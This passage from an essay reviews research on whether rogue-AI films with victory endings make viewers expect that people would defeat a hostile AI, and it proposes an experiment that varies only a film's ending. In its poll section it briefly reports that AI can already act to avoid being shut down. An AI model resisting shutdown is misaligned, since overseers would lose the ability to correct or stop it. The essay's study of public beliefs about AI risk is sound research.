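People who watched more fiction believed more strongly in a just world, while people who watched more television overall were more likely to see the world as mean and scary. If contented people simply watched more television, total viewing should also have been associated with just-world belief. The difference suggests that the kind of program matters, perhaps because the news reports many disasters and crimes that never reach a satisfying conclusion.

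Believing that the world is dangerous is compatible with believing that the guilty get caught. A viewer could learn both from a crime drama that opens with a murder and closes with an arrest.

### What the surveys can't show

OnFiction took Appel's results as evidence that television affects what people believe. But Appel questioned each person only once, and the results would look the same if beliefs affected what people watch. Somebody who thinks crime usually pays may find a tidy detective series irritating and watch football instead. Something else could also influence both. People who have had fairly comfortable lives might have more free evenings for drama and more reason to think the world is fair.

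To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people for years or randomly assign some of them to watch more fiction. Seat-belt advice in a story can influence readers, but Appel told Psychology Today (2008) that it would be "a bigger surprise" to show that just-world belief is a media effect, because people acquire that belief through a much larger process of socialization.

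A later German survey gives the theory less support. Bilandzic, Schnell and Sukalla (2019), in *The Cultivation of Idealistic Moral Expectations*, put Appel's six statements to 520 adults who matched the population in age, gender and education. They expected fans of crime drama to believe more strongly in a just world, since the genre is about catching wrongdoers, but the correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For total viewing time, it was 0.08. Each extra hour of television a day was associated with a rise in just-world belief of roughly 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, which was marginally significant.

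Unlike Appel, who added up four kinds of fiction, including films, Bilandzic and colleagues asked about series and tested one genre at a time. Crime drama may also have been a poor choice, because viewers can't learn that justice always wins from programs in which they don't see it win. In a pretest, 291 other people rated how well a description of a just world fitted crime series, and the average was only 4.4 out of 7. One of the shows in the pretest was *True Detective*, which offers little reassurance that the world is just.

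The best predictor of just-world belief was how easily people get drawn into stories. Those who said they were often on the edge of their seats, or got caught up in characters' feelings, believed more strongly in a just world. The correlation was 0.20, which accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in just-world belief. This fits the idea that absorbed viewers learn more from fiction, but it could also mean that trusting people are more easily absorbed.

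The participants watched about three hours of television a day, and their average score for belief in a just world, where people get what they deserve, was 3.35 out of 7, a little below the midpoint. If fiction had been teaching them this belief, most of them still didn't hold it strongly.

### Fiction can change beliefs

The theory is more plausible because experiments show that stories can change what people believe about the real world. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) gave 81 people either a story containing false claims about real topics or a control story. Those who read the false claims became more likely to believe them, and the effect was larger in a group tested two weeks later. The anxiety that Daniel and colleagues measured after *The Day After* faded within three days, so beliefs picked up from fiction may outlast the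 feelings that came with them.

In an experiment described in Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, Diana Mutz and Lilach Nir showed 86 people one of two episodes of *Law & Order*. In one episode, detectives work heroically to keep a suspected child molester from going free. In the other, an innocent man has spent 12 years in prison because a fingerprint expert gave false testimony. Viewers of the second episode supported the death penalty less, though neither plot was about it.

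The viewers who watched the heroic detectives were more likely to agree that the legal system protects criminals too much. They apparently sided with the detectives and wanted the law to help them more. If success on screen simply reassured people, these viewers might have been more satisfied with the system. But the two episodes differ in many ways besides their outcomes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a success. It also measured attitudes after a single episode. Mutz told Omnia that the cumulative effect of so much fiction, in which "happy endings and justice for all are in abundance", still needs study.

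### From a just world to a rescue

Fiction could strengthen just-world belief without making viewers expect humanity to survive a dangerous AI. In a just world, people get what they deserve, and a viewer might think that people who build such a machine deserve what it does to them. Cameron has said that *Terminator 2* is about our own dehumanizing behavior, and a viewer who believes in a just world and takes that seriously could leave the cinema less hopeful.

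A rogue-AI film with a victory ending could teach its audience at least three things: that AI is dangerous, that people could overcome the danger, and that somebody will. A viewer can believe the first two without believing the third. For example, someone who watches *Terminator 2* could come to fear military AI and think that a well-timed intervention might stop it, but doubt that any real engineer would help destroy his own work as Miles Dyson does.

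People who think that AI is dangerous, and that humans could control it but won't bother, have a good reason to campaign. They would have much less reason if they were certain that somebody would deal with it. A poll that asks only whether people are worried about AI doesn't distinguish between these two views.

### What viewers of AI films believe

Most Americans have seen a film with a dangerous AI in it. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. This makes the films' influence harder to study, because few people are left to compare with those who have seen them.

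The closest look at whether these films shape beliefs about AI is a survey of 1,222 US residents from spring 2020, reported in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022). Respondents ticked what they thought AI might be able to do from a list. About 19 percent ticked "take over the world", while half ticked "replace human jobs". When asked where they got their information about AI, 560 named entertainment media, almost as many as named the news.

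People who named entertainment as a source of information were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were somewhat more likely to think it could replace jobs and run surveillance, but so were people who followed the news. The finding about AI taking over is surprising if films spread the fear of a robot uprising, but people may be bad at knowing where their ideas come from. Someone who saw *The Matrix* at fifteen, for example, might not think of it as a source.

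Nader and colleagues got clearer results when they asked whether entertainment depicts AI realistically. They report that people who said it did were 1.3 times as likely to believe AI could take over the world and 2.8 times as likely to be optimistic about AI's future. These are odds ratios, which sound larger than the differences they describe. By the paper's counts, 24 percent of those who found the depictions realistic thought AI could take over, against 19 percent of those who found them unrealistic. Chance could easily produce a gap that small in groups of this size. The paper reports a significant relationship, but its test may have included people who were undecided about realism. The difference in optimism is much less likely to be due to chance. Among people who took a side, 83 percent of those who found the depictions realistic were optimistic, compared with 64 percent of those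 who didn't.

Optimism about AI's future isn't the same as confidence that people would defeat a hostile AI, so this pattern may not be good-story bias, which would raise belief in both the danger and the happy ending. The people who found the depictions realistic were also far more likely to say they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI, so some of them may have been thinking of *Her* or *Wall-E*. And optimism about the technology could just as easily lead people to believe that AI resembles the films as result from that belief.

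The survey asked how realistic and how positive particular titles were, but it did not ask about their endings, including whether the defeat of VIKI, the AI villain in *I, Robot*, was realistic. Just over half of the respondents called the AI in that film realistic, compared with 35 percent for the *Terminator* series. In the focus groups that preceded the survey, people watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001* and *Age of Ultron* and discussed whether such disasters could happen. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic. That participant expected an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to destroy the world by accident, which is quite unlike what happens in the films.

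### Science fiction and killer robots

Films might affect policy views even if they don't change people's forecasts. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this with the proposed ban on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots. They report in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their opinion of the weapons and half afterwards. If thinking about such films changes people's opinions, the two halves should have answered differently. The researchers also varied whether the survey used the phrase "killer robots".

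Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People opposed the weapons about equally whatever the survey called them, as Carpenter had found in an earlier survey. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill.

The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, and even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter didn't choose who became a fan, so the films may not have caused the overall difference. But they randomized the order of the questions, which makes it more likely that reminding fans of the films strengthened their opposition.

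This is some evidence against the idea that rogue-AI films make people complacent. Many of the films fans had seen presumably end with people beating the machines, yet fans were keener to stop real ones. They might have been confident of winning a war against robots and still have preferred not to start one. As with the nuclear activists Fiske studied, people can take political action without being confident they would survive the disaster.

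Surveys on other technologies also suggest that science fiction does more than frighten people. Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, surveyed 1,015 Americans and found that those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of uploading human minds to computers. Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues found that people who paid more attention to science fiction saw both more risks and more benefits in editing human genes. Like Appel's surveys, these can't show whether the interest in science fiction or the attitudes came first.

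Newer research has measured how people's views of AI risk change, but apparently not in response to fiction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), some participants answered the same questions before and after reading articles about severe risks to society. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a similar design at a Harvard book talk. Researchers could replace the articles or the talk with a film and ask viewers whether they expect a rescue, as well as how dangerous they think AI is.

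### "Cannot just be shut off"

Some people say in surveys that we could simply switch off a dangerous AI, but fewer than one might expect. In 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 31 percent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their written explanations by theme. The most common, at 36 percent, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23 percent didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent said it wasn't a threat yet.

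Only 8.8 percent of those who disagreed, or about 3 percent of everyone in the survey, argued that AI would remain under human control. Most of them thought a machine could do only what people had programmed it to do. One respondent admitted they didn't understand AI well, but didn't see why the computer running a dangerous one "cannot just be shut off".

These figures probably understate how many people rely on the idea, because people often leave their assumptions out of a short written answer. Someone who says we needn't worry now because AI isn't a threat yet seems to assume that there will be time to act later and that somebody will know what to do. Rethink Priorities similarly notes that such answers may depend on unstated premises, including that people could respond quickly enough. So some of the 22 percent may also be expecting a rescue.

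Another 2.9 percent dismissed the danger as science fiction. One of them thought that the people who worry about it "watch a little too many sci fi movies". This suggests another way rogue-AI films could make people less concerned, regardless of how they end. A viewer who associates an AI takeover with Arnold Schwarzenegger may find it hard to take a scientist's warning seriously.

Experts also disagree about the off switch. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated the claim "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.76, slightly toward disagreement. Those who wanted to build artificial general intelligence soon averaged 3.4, while those who thought nobody should ever build it averaged 1.8. Believing in an off switch is a sensible reason to support building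 such a system soon, but some experts may believe in the switch because they already want to build the system.

### Losing control without losing everything

Many people expect to lose control of AI but don't expect it to destroy humanity. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts how likely various developments were within ten years. Converted to a scale from -100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen), the public's answers averaged +18 for "can no longer be controlled by humans" and -20 for "destroys humanity." One possible explanation is that they expect people to recover somehow.

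The gap could have other explanations. People may think an uncontrolled AI might do no great harm, do a lot of harm without killing everyone, or take more than ten years to kill everyone. The experts' averages were further apart than the public's, at -24 for losing control and -76 for destruction. If a larger gap meant that people had learned more from victory endings, AI experts would have learned more than the public, which is hard to believe. Each person also rated only 15 of the 71 developments, so few people rated both loss of control and destruction.

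The Future of Life Institute, which ran the contest that *Writing Doom* won, asked Americans more directly whether somebody will prevent dangerous AI. It commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025. In that poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 66 percent said that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Only 23 percent expected the government or the limits of technology to prevent superhuman AI, and 67 percent expected somebody to develop it.

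So most respondents see a danger, and few expect anybody to stop superhuman AI from being built. They could still expect somebody to defeat it afterwards, but the survey had no question about that. The institute campaigns against superhuman AI, and respondents first read a description of it that mentioned critics' warnings of "extreme risks", which may have increased their concern.

People who knew less about AI were more likely to think that superhuman AI would be prevented. On the survey's test of what current systems can do, 31 percent of low scorers thought so, compared with 15 percent of high scorers. Fewer than half of all respondents knew that AI can already act to avoid being shut down. Somebody who doesn't know this has little reason to doubt that people could switch an AI off, whatever films they have seen. But 36 percent of those who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert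 also expected prevention.

Americans don't have much faith in the government to rescue them. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 36 percent were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down slightly from 39 percent in 2023. In an NBC News poll covered by The Washington Times (2026), voters trusted neither party to handle the issues AI will create. These answers don't suggest that the public assumes the authorities will take care of the problem, though people may still have faith in scientists, companies or an unexpected hero.

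### Other sources of confidence

People could expect a rescue without having seen one in a film. Almost everyone has turned off a misbehaving computer, and this has nearly always worked. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents couldn't get Siri to take down a text message reliably and concluded that dangerous AI was a long way off. Such experience is a poor guide to a machine that has copied itself elsewhere or made itself too useful to unplug, but people have far more of it than they have of AI films.

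Better-informed people can draw similar confidence from history. Engineers repaired the world's computers before the year 2000, and governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* bases its case for continued human control on continuity with earlier technologies. It predicts that people and organizations will mostly stay in charge of advanced AI, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. It also calls the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Whether or not they find this argument persuasive, people are unlikely to have learned it from a film like *Eagle Eye*.

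Trust in experts may also lead people to expect a rescue. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, university researchers were among the people Americans most trusted for guidance on AI safety, although one in five trusted nobody. People who assume these researchers are working on the problem may reasonably leave it to them, as most people leave bridge safety to engineers. But the poll measured only trust, not whether people believed the researchers would succeed.

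General optimism could also lead people to expect a rescue. Bostrom noted that most people think they are less likely than others to suffer common misfortunes, and they may be similarly optimistic about humanity's prospects. Rubin and Peplau suggest that everyone may have some version of just-world belief in early childhood, which would be before they have watched much science fiction. Fairy tales and cartoons might contribute at that age, but so might parents who punish bad behavior and reward good. If viewers already expect a rescue, films may be popular partly because they match that expectation.

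Recent changes in opinion also suggest that films influence people's overall feelings about AI fairly weakly. In the spring of 2020, 49 percent of Nader's respondents were optimistic about AI's future and 20 percent were pessimistic. In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), only 25 percent were optimistic about AI's effects on society and 51 percent were pessimistic. The difference in questions probably can't explain such a large reversal. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes toward AI had improved for two years and then worsened, especially among young adults.

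The films people have seen over a lifetime don't change that fast. But between 2020 and 2026, AI became something people used at work and worried about losing their jobs to. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of respondents in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The fears the article mentions are about jobs and education. None of this shows whether the same people think humanity would win a fight against a machine. They may have become much more worried about AI in general while still assuming, if they think about it at all, that somebody would find a way to stop an attack.

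## Experiments that change only the ending

An experiment can isolate the effect of an ending by randomly assigning readers to one of two versions of a story that differ only on the last page. Any reliable difference in what the two groups believe afterwards then comes from that page. Surveys of the audience of *The Day After* can't show what its ending contributed, because nobody made a second version in which diplomats prevent the war. Researchers have run experiments that change only the ending with stories and messages about drunk driving, soda and climate change, but apparently never with a story about a rogue AI.

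### A happy ending can strengthen a warning

*Happily Ever After* (Hamby and Brinberg, 2016) reports three studies that compared happy and unhappy endings in cautionary stories, which warn the audience about something. Happy endings led people to reflect more on the meaning of the whole story, and they then agreed more with its message.

A character can survive a danger without making it look harmless. The simplest worry about happy endings, that relief makes people think the danger wasn't so bad and forget the warning, overlooks this. Suppose a driver sends a text, hits a tree, recovers and keeps his phone in the glove box from then on. Readers have seen texting nearly kill him, and his new habit makes the lesson clear. If he had died, some readers might have been too upset to think about the lesson, or might have decided that such things happen only to other people.

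A vaccination experiment suggests the same thing, although its videos differed in more than their endings. In FSU College of Medicine's *Impact of Cancer Survivor Narratives on HPV Vaccination*, 948 American parents each watched one of four videos about a virus that causes cancer. Parents who heard from a cancer survivor reported stronger intentions to vaccinate their children. The survivor's recovery evidently didn't make them complacent about cancer.

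Hamby and Brinberg's result is less reassuring about whether films teach people to expect a rescue. They measured agreement with whatever the story implied. A rogue-AI film in which people win implies both that the machine is dangerous and that people can beat it, so a happy ending might strengthen both beliefs.

It may also matter whether a character learns something. In *Terminator 2*, Miles Dyson helps destroy his own work, much as the driver puts away his phone, whereas Tony Stark goes free at the end of *Age of Ultron*.

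### Cutting the last four seconds

A New Zealand road-safety advertisement stops time just before two cars collide. The drivers admit their mistakes to each other, then time resumes and they crash. Orazi, Lei and Bove showed the advertisement to 131 students, some of whom saw a version without the last four seconds (*The Effect of Ending Disclosure on the Persuasiveness of Narrative PSAs*, 2021). The students then rated, from 1 to 7, whether they would keep to the speed limit and whether the government should pay for more road-safety campaigns. Those who saw the crash averaged 6.10, and the others 5.63.

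The gap is about 0.44 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary, so dividing by it lets us compare experiments that use different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

In a second experiment, 140 students read about four friends who leave a pub drunk and drive to a party. One version stops at the screech of brakes after the driver runs a red light, and the other adds that the car kills a motorcyclist. The death made readers 0.34 standard deviations more supportive of tougher traffic penalties and more government spending on campaigns. This effect was only just statistically significant, and it fell slightly short of significance when Orazi and colleagues controlled for age and gender.

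The third experiment addressed the objection that people who didn't see the ending might have imagined a milder one. In this story, someone who has drunk soda nearly every day for eight years goes to get test results, and the doctor starts talking with a worried expression. Of 77 people who read only that far, 89 percent guessed diabetes. Another 110 people read the story with or without the diagnosis. Those who read the diagnosis were more determined to cut down on sugar, by 0.66 standard deviations, although most of the others had presumably guessed it.

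Orazi and colleagues think that people who have to work out an ending have less attention left for how the characters could have avoided it. Readers who knew the outcome did report thinking more about this, and they weren't more afraid. But the questionnaire may have exaggerated the difference. One item asked whether readers had thought about how other actions could have avoided "the outcome", an odd question for people who hadn't been told what it was. The results on persuasion don't have this problem.

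Only 55 to 70 people saw each version, and an experiment of that size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Effects detected in small studies also tend to be overestimates.

In a fourth experiment, with 165 Americans who drank at least once a week, the effect depended on how much people disliked uncertainty. Those who disliked it were more persuaded when the story included the death. People who scored near the bottom of the scale were more persuaded without the death, but there were probably very few of them.

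### What counts as unresolved?

These results may not apply to most of the unresolved endings in rogue-AI films, because Orazi and colleagues' cut stories withhold the outcome. Viewers of *The Terminator* see how Sarah's fight ends and know that a war is coming. The cut stories are more like *A House of Dynamite*, which also withholds its outcome. If the findings carry over to feature films, Bigelow would have persuaded more people by showing Chicago destroyed.

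A machine-wins ending like that of *Colossus* best matches the stories that end with a death or a diagnosis. Viewers know how badly things turned out and can look back for the mistake, which was Forbin's decision to give up control permanently. The mistake in the drunk-driving story is also clear, because somebody has just suggested a taxi. In *The Terminator*, the people who will connect Skynet to the missiles never appear, so the audience has little to look back on. If Orazi and colleagues are right about why a bad ending persuades, such an ending should work best when the film also shows a choice somebody could have made differently.

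None of their four experiments included a happy ending. Happy endings are also rare in real campaigns. Of 74 cautionary advertisements that ran in 12 European countries in 2019, 60 percent showed a bad outcome, 38 percent showed no outcome, and 2 percent ended well.

Lookadoo's doctoral dissertation, *The Addition of Valence and Narrative Endings' Influence*, compared a story that ended uncertainly with versions that ended in a denial or an apology. The ending made no significant difference to how much risk the 272 participants perceived. But with about 90 people per ending, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

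### Hopeful and bleak endings about climate change

Climate change is a better stand-in for AI than soda is, because no individual can prevent it by changing a habit. Three American experiments published in 2020 compared climate messages that differed only in whether they ended optimistically or pessimistically. Even the pessimistic ending left open the possibility that people could turn things around.

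In the first experiment, 200 people read one of the two texts and then rated the risk from global warming on a scale from 0 to 7. The average rating was 5.66 with the pessimistic ending and 5.20 with the optimistic one, a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the second, 449 people watched a video whose last six seconds had been professionally re-edited, and also read the matching end of the text. The averages were 5.56 with the pessimistic ending and 5.17 with the optimistic one, a similar difference that was statistically significant. In both experiments, people found the pessimistic version more emotionally intense.

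So a bleaker ending probably makes people see a somewhat larger risk. The third experiment asked a nationally representative sample of 1,115 people whether they believed their own actions influence climate change. It also added a fatalistic ending, which suggested it was too late. The three groups gave practically the same answer. The published statistics imply that the group averages differed by at most about 0.05 points on a four-point scale. With at least 365 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

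The researchers nevertheless concluded that pessimistic endings strengthen people's belief that their actions matter, because these endings arouse emotion and people who felt more emotion held the belief more strongly. But they didn't randomize how much emotion people felt. People who already care about the climate probably find these messages more intense and also think their own efforts count. If the pessimistic endings did strengthen the belief through emotion, something else about them must have weakened it by about the same amount.

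The fatalistic ending did not make participants give up, which is relevant to the objection that people will do so if they see the heroes lose. However, many participants may not have taken in how bleak the ending was. Asked whether the message ended on a positive note, they rated the fatalistic version 2.98 and the pessimistic one 3.36. Readers in the first experiment had rated their pessimistic text only 1.92.

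People's confidence in their own influence may also be hard to change with a story. In a laboratory experiment by Corazzini, Diamante and Maggian (2026), participants believed they could affect the outcome whichever narrative they received, even though they couldn't. They changed their minds when they saw unambiguous evidence.

### Why a happy ending wins in one study and loses in another

Hamby and Brinberg's results are compatible with those of Orazi and colleagues, who compared a bad ending with a missing one. Both could hold if a good ending persuades best, a bad one next and a missing one least. The climate results, in which the bleak ending did better, are harder to reconcile with Hamby and Brinberg's.

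Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. An experiment on AI found that how large a danger seems to people can change separately from what they think they should do about it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a forum post by Johanna about an Oxford master's dissertation, describes giving 1,200 Americans one of three articles on catastrophic risk from AI, or no article. One article covered only the risks, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

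The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most, and the hopeful article raised them least. Nine percent of those who read the frightening article called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent of those who read nothing. When Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, all three articles raised support compared with reading nothing. Support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

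Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, which helps explain why they supported it despite being less frightened. They also found the article more credible. *Narratives of hope and concern?*, a climate experiment, found a similar effect on the credibility of a fictional scientist who told a personal story. People rated him more credible when he was optimistic than when he was neutral, but ratings of the pessimistic version didn't differ reliably from those of the other two.

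Johanna's articles differed in much more than their endings, and a reader of the post pointed out that with only one article per emotion, some feature other than emotion could explain the results. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, this is the AI experiment that comes closest to changing only the ending, because the fearful and mixed articles give nearly the same warning and the mixed one adds a hopeful ending.

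The subject of the story matters too. Hamby, Brinberg and Daniloski (2017), in *Reflecting on the Journey*, found that stories persuade partly by bringing back memories that help readers connect the story to their own lives. A story about a drunk driver may remind readers of a night when they drove home after too many beers, and they can resolve to take a taxi next time. Readers have no memories of an AI takeover, and no similar resolution would keep a government from connecting a computer to its missiles.

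Stories about collective dangers can move people without changing their policy views. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or a letter from the future, written for some parents as if by their own child. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity.

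Length may be the largest difference between these experiments and films. The drunk-driving story takes a minute or two to read, so the motorcyclist's death is a big part of it. A rogue-AI film spends perhaps a hundred minutes on the danger and ten on the victory, which most viewers see coming. *Emotional shifts, event-congruent emotions, and transportation in narrative persuasion* (Schmidt, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) shows that what comes before a happy ending can change its effect. In one experiment, 100 people listened to a nine-minute story about a student who drops out of his course and is glad of it ten years later. When his parents announce that they are moving to China, he feels inspired in one version and abandoned in the other, but both versions end identically. Listeners were more persuaded that dropping out can be right when the story stayed cheerful throughout. A film that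 frightens people for most of its length may not benefit from a happy ending as much as a short story does.

### Recent AI studies ask about other things

No experiment so far seems to have measured whether viewers think people could beat a rogue AI. Johanna's question about regulation concerns preventing a disaster. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, but compared themes, not endings. It found that risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilize people, and the risk of extinction the least likely.

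The Harvard book talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* changed people's estimates of the danger, especially among those who knew little about the subject. In that group, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. But the survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a severe loss of human power if its development went unimpeded, so someone who answered 90 percent might still have been confident that people would intervene.

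### The missing experiment

The experiment needs one AI story with three endings. Suppose a company's AI seizes a city's power grid, and an engineer fights her way into the data center. In the victory version, she wipes the AI, the power returns, and the mayor announces that it is over. In the containment version, she traps the AI on a drive and locks the drive in a vault. In the unresolved version, she wipes the AI, but then a rival company switches on another one built from the same research.

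All three groups should hear about the rival early. Otherwise the unresolved ending will give its viewers an extra fact, and the experiment will partly measure the effect of that fact. The endings should also be equally long and well acted. Before the experiment, a separate group should watch the endings and say whether the danger is over, to check that viewers notice the difference.

Researchers could show *Terminator 2* with either its released ending or the playground ending Cameron also shot, though they would need people who hadn't already seen the film. Both versions include the successful raid on Cyberdyne, so they differ less than a true victory and a truly unresolved ending would. Showing a whole film is feasible. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues had people watch either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or an unrelated film, and questioned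 them twice.

Afterwards, everybody would answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, one for each belief a victory ending might teach:

- How likely is it that an AI will one day turn against people on a large scale?
- If one did, how likely is it that people could stop it by doing everything they should?
- If one did, how likely is it that somebody really would stop it in time?

A fourth question could be how likely it is that somebody would build another such machine after people had destroyed the first. This would test whether viewers notice the conditions that led to the machine being built. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* is a useful precedent for asking about remedies. It includes a question about how far testing an AI system can prevent harmful uses, and people could answer that they were unsure.

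An experiment comparing two endings would need about 393 people per ending to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is the difference between average answers of, say, 50 and 56 percent. This calculation uses the usual standards of an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if it exists and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The formula for the number of people per ending is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.84 from the 80 percent. These rounded values give 392, and less rounding gives 393.

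A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is a sensible target because the climate endings changed perceived risk by slightly more than that. Stronger treatments don't always have larger effects. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote for about six minutes, with an AI's help, about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story or writing about something unrelated, this changed their policy attitudes by 0.10 to 0.67 standard deviations, depending on the topic and the comparison. If a film's ending has an effect of only 0.1 standard deviations, each group would need about 1,570 people to detect it.

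Three endings with 393 people each require 1,179 participants. A fourth group should watch an unrelated film, which brings the total to 1,572. Without that group, researchers who found the victory group more confident than the unresolved group couldn't tell which ending had changed people's minds. The rogue-AI film might also have no effect on beliefs. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, British and Belgian participants enjoyed an episode of *The X-Files* about a conspiracy but were no more inclined to believe in conspiracies afterwards.

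The researchers should also decide in advance that the main comparison is between how the victory and unresolved groups answer whether somebody really would stop the machine. Giving equal weight to all three pairs of endings would require a stricter threshold and about 524 people per group. They should ask everyone the same questions again two weeks later, because beliefs picked up from fiction can grow stronger with time, and recruit extra people to allow for dropouts. It would also help to record how much participants already knew about AI, since Ashkinaze and colleagues mostly found larger effects among people who knew little about the topic.

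If victory endings teach people to leave the problem to others, the victory group should be the most confident that somebody would stop the machine. If they mainly teach that the problem can be solved, that group should give a higher answer to the second question without a similar rise on the third. That pattern would fit Kirby's idea that films prompt action by showing people they can prevent a disaster. Some evidence suggests that a story can raise this kind of confidence, at least briefly. *Empowering Stories* found that readers who got absorbed in a story with a strong protagonist felt more in control of their own lives, though this may not make them more confident in humanity.

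To test the cumulative effect of many films, researchers could send people one film a week for two months. One group would get mostly films in which humans win, and the other mostly films in which the machines win or the outcome is unresolved. Few films exist in more than one version, so the groups would have to watch different films and would no longer differ only in the endings they saw. Participants would also have seen many rogue-AI films before they signed up, so eight more might not make much difference.
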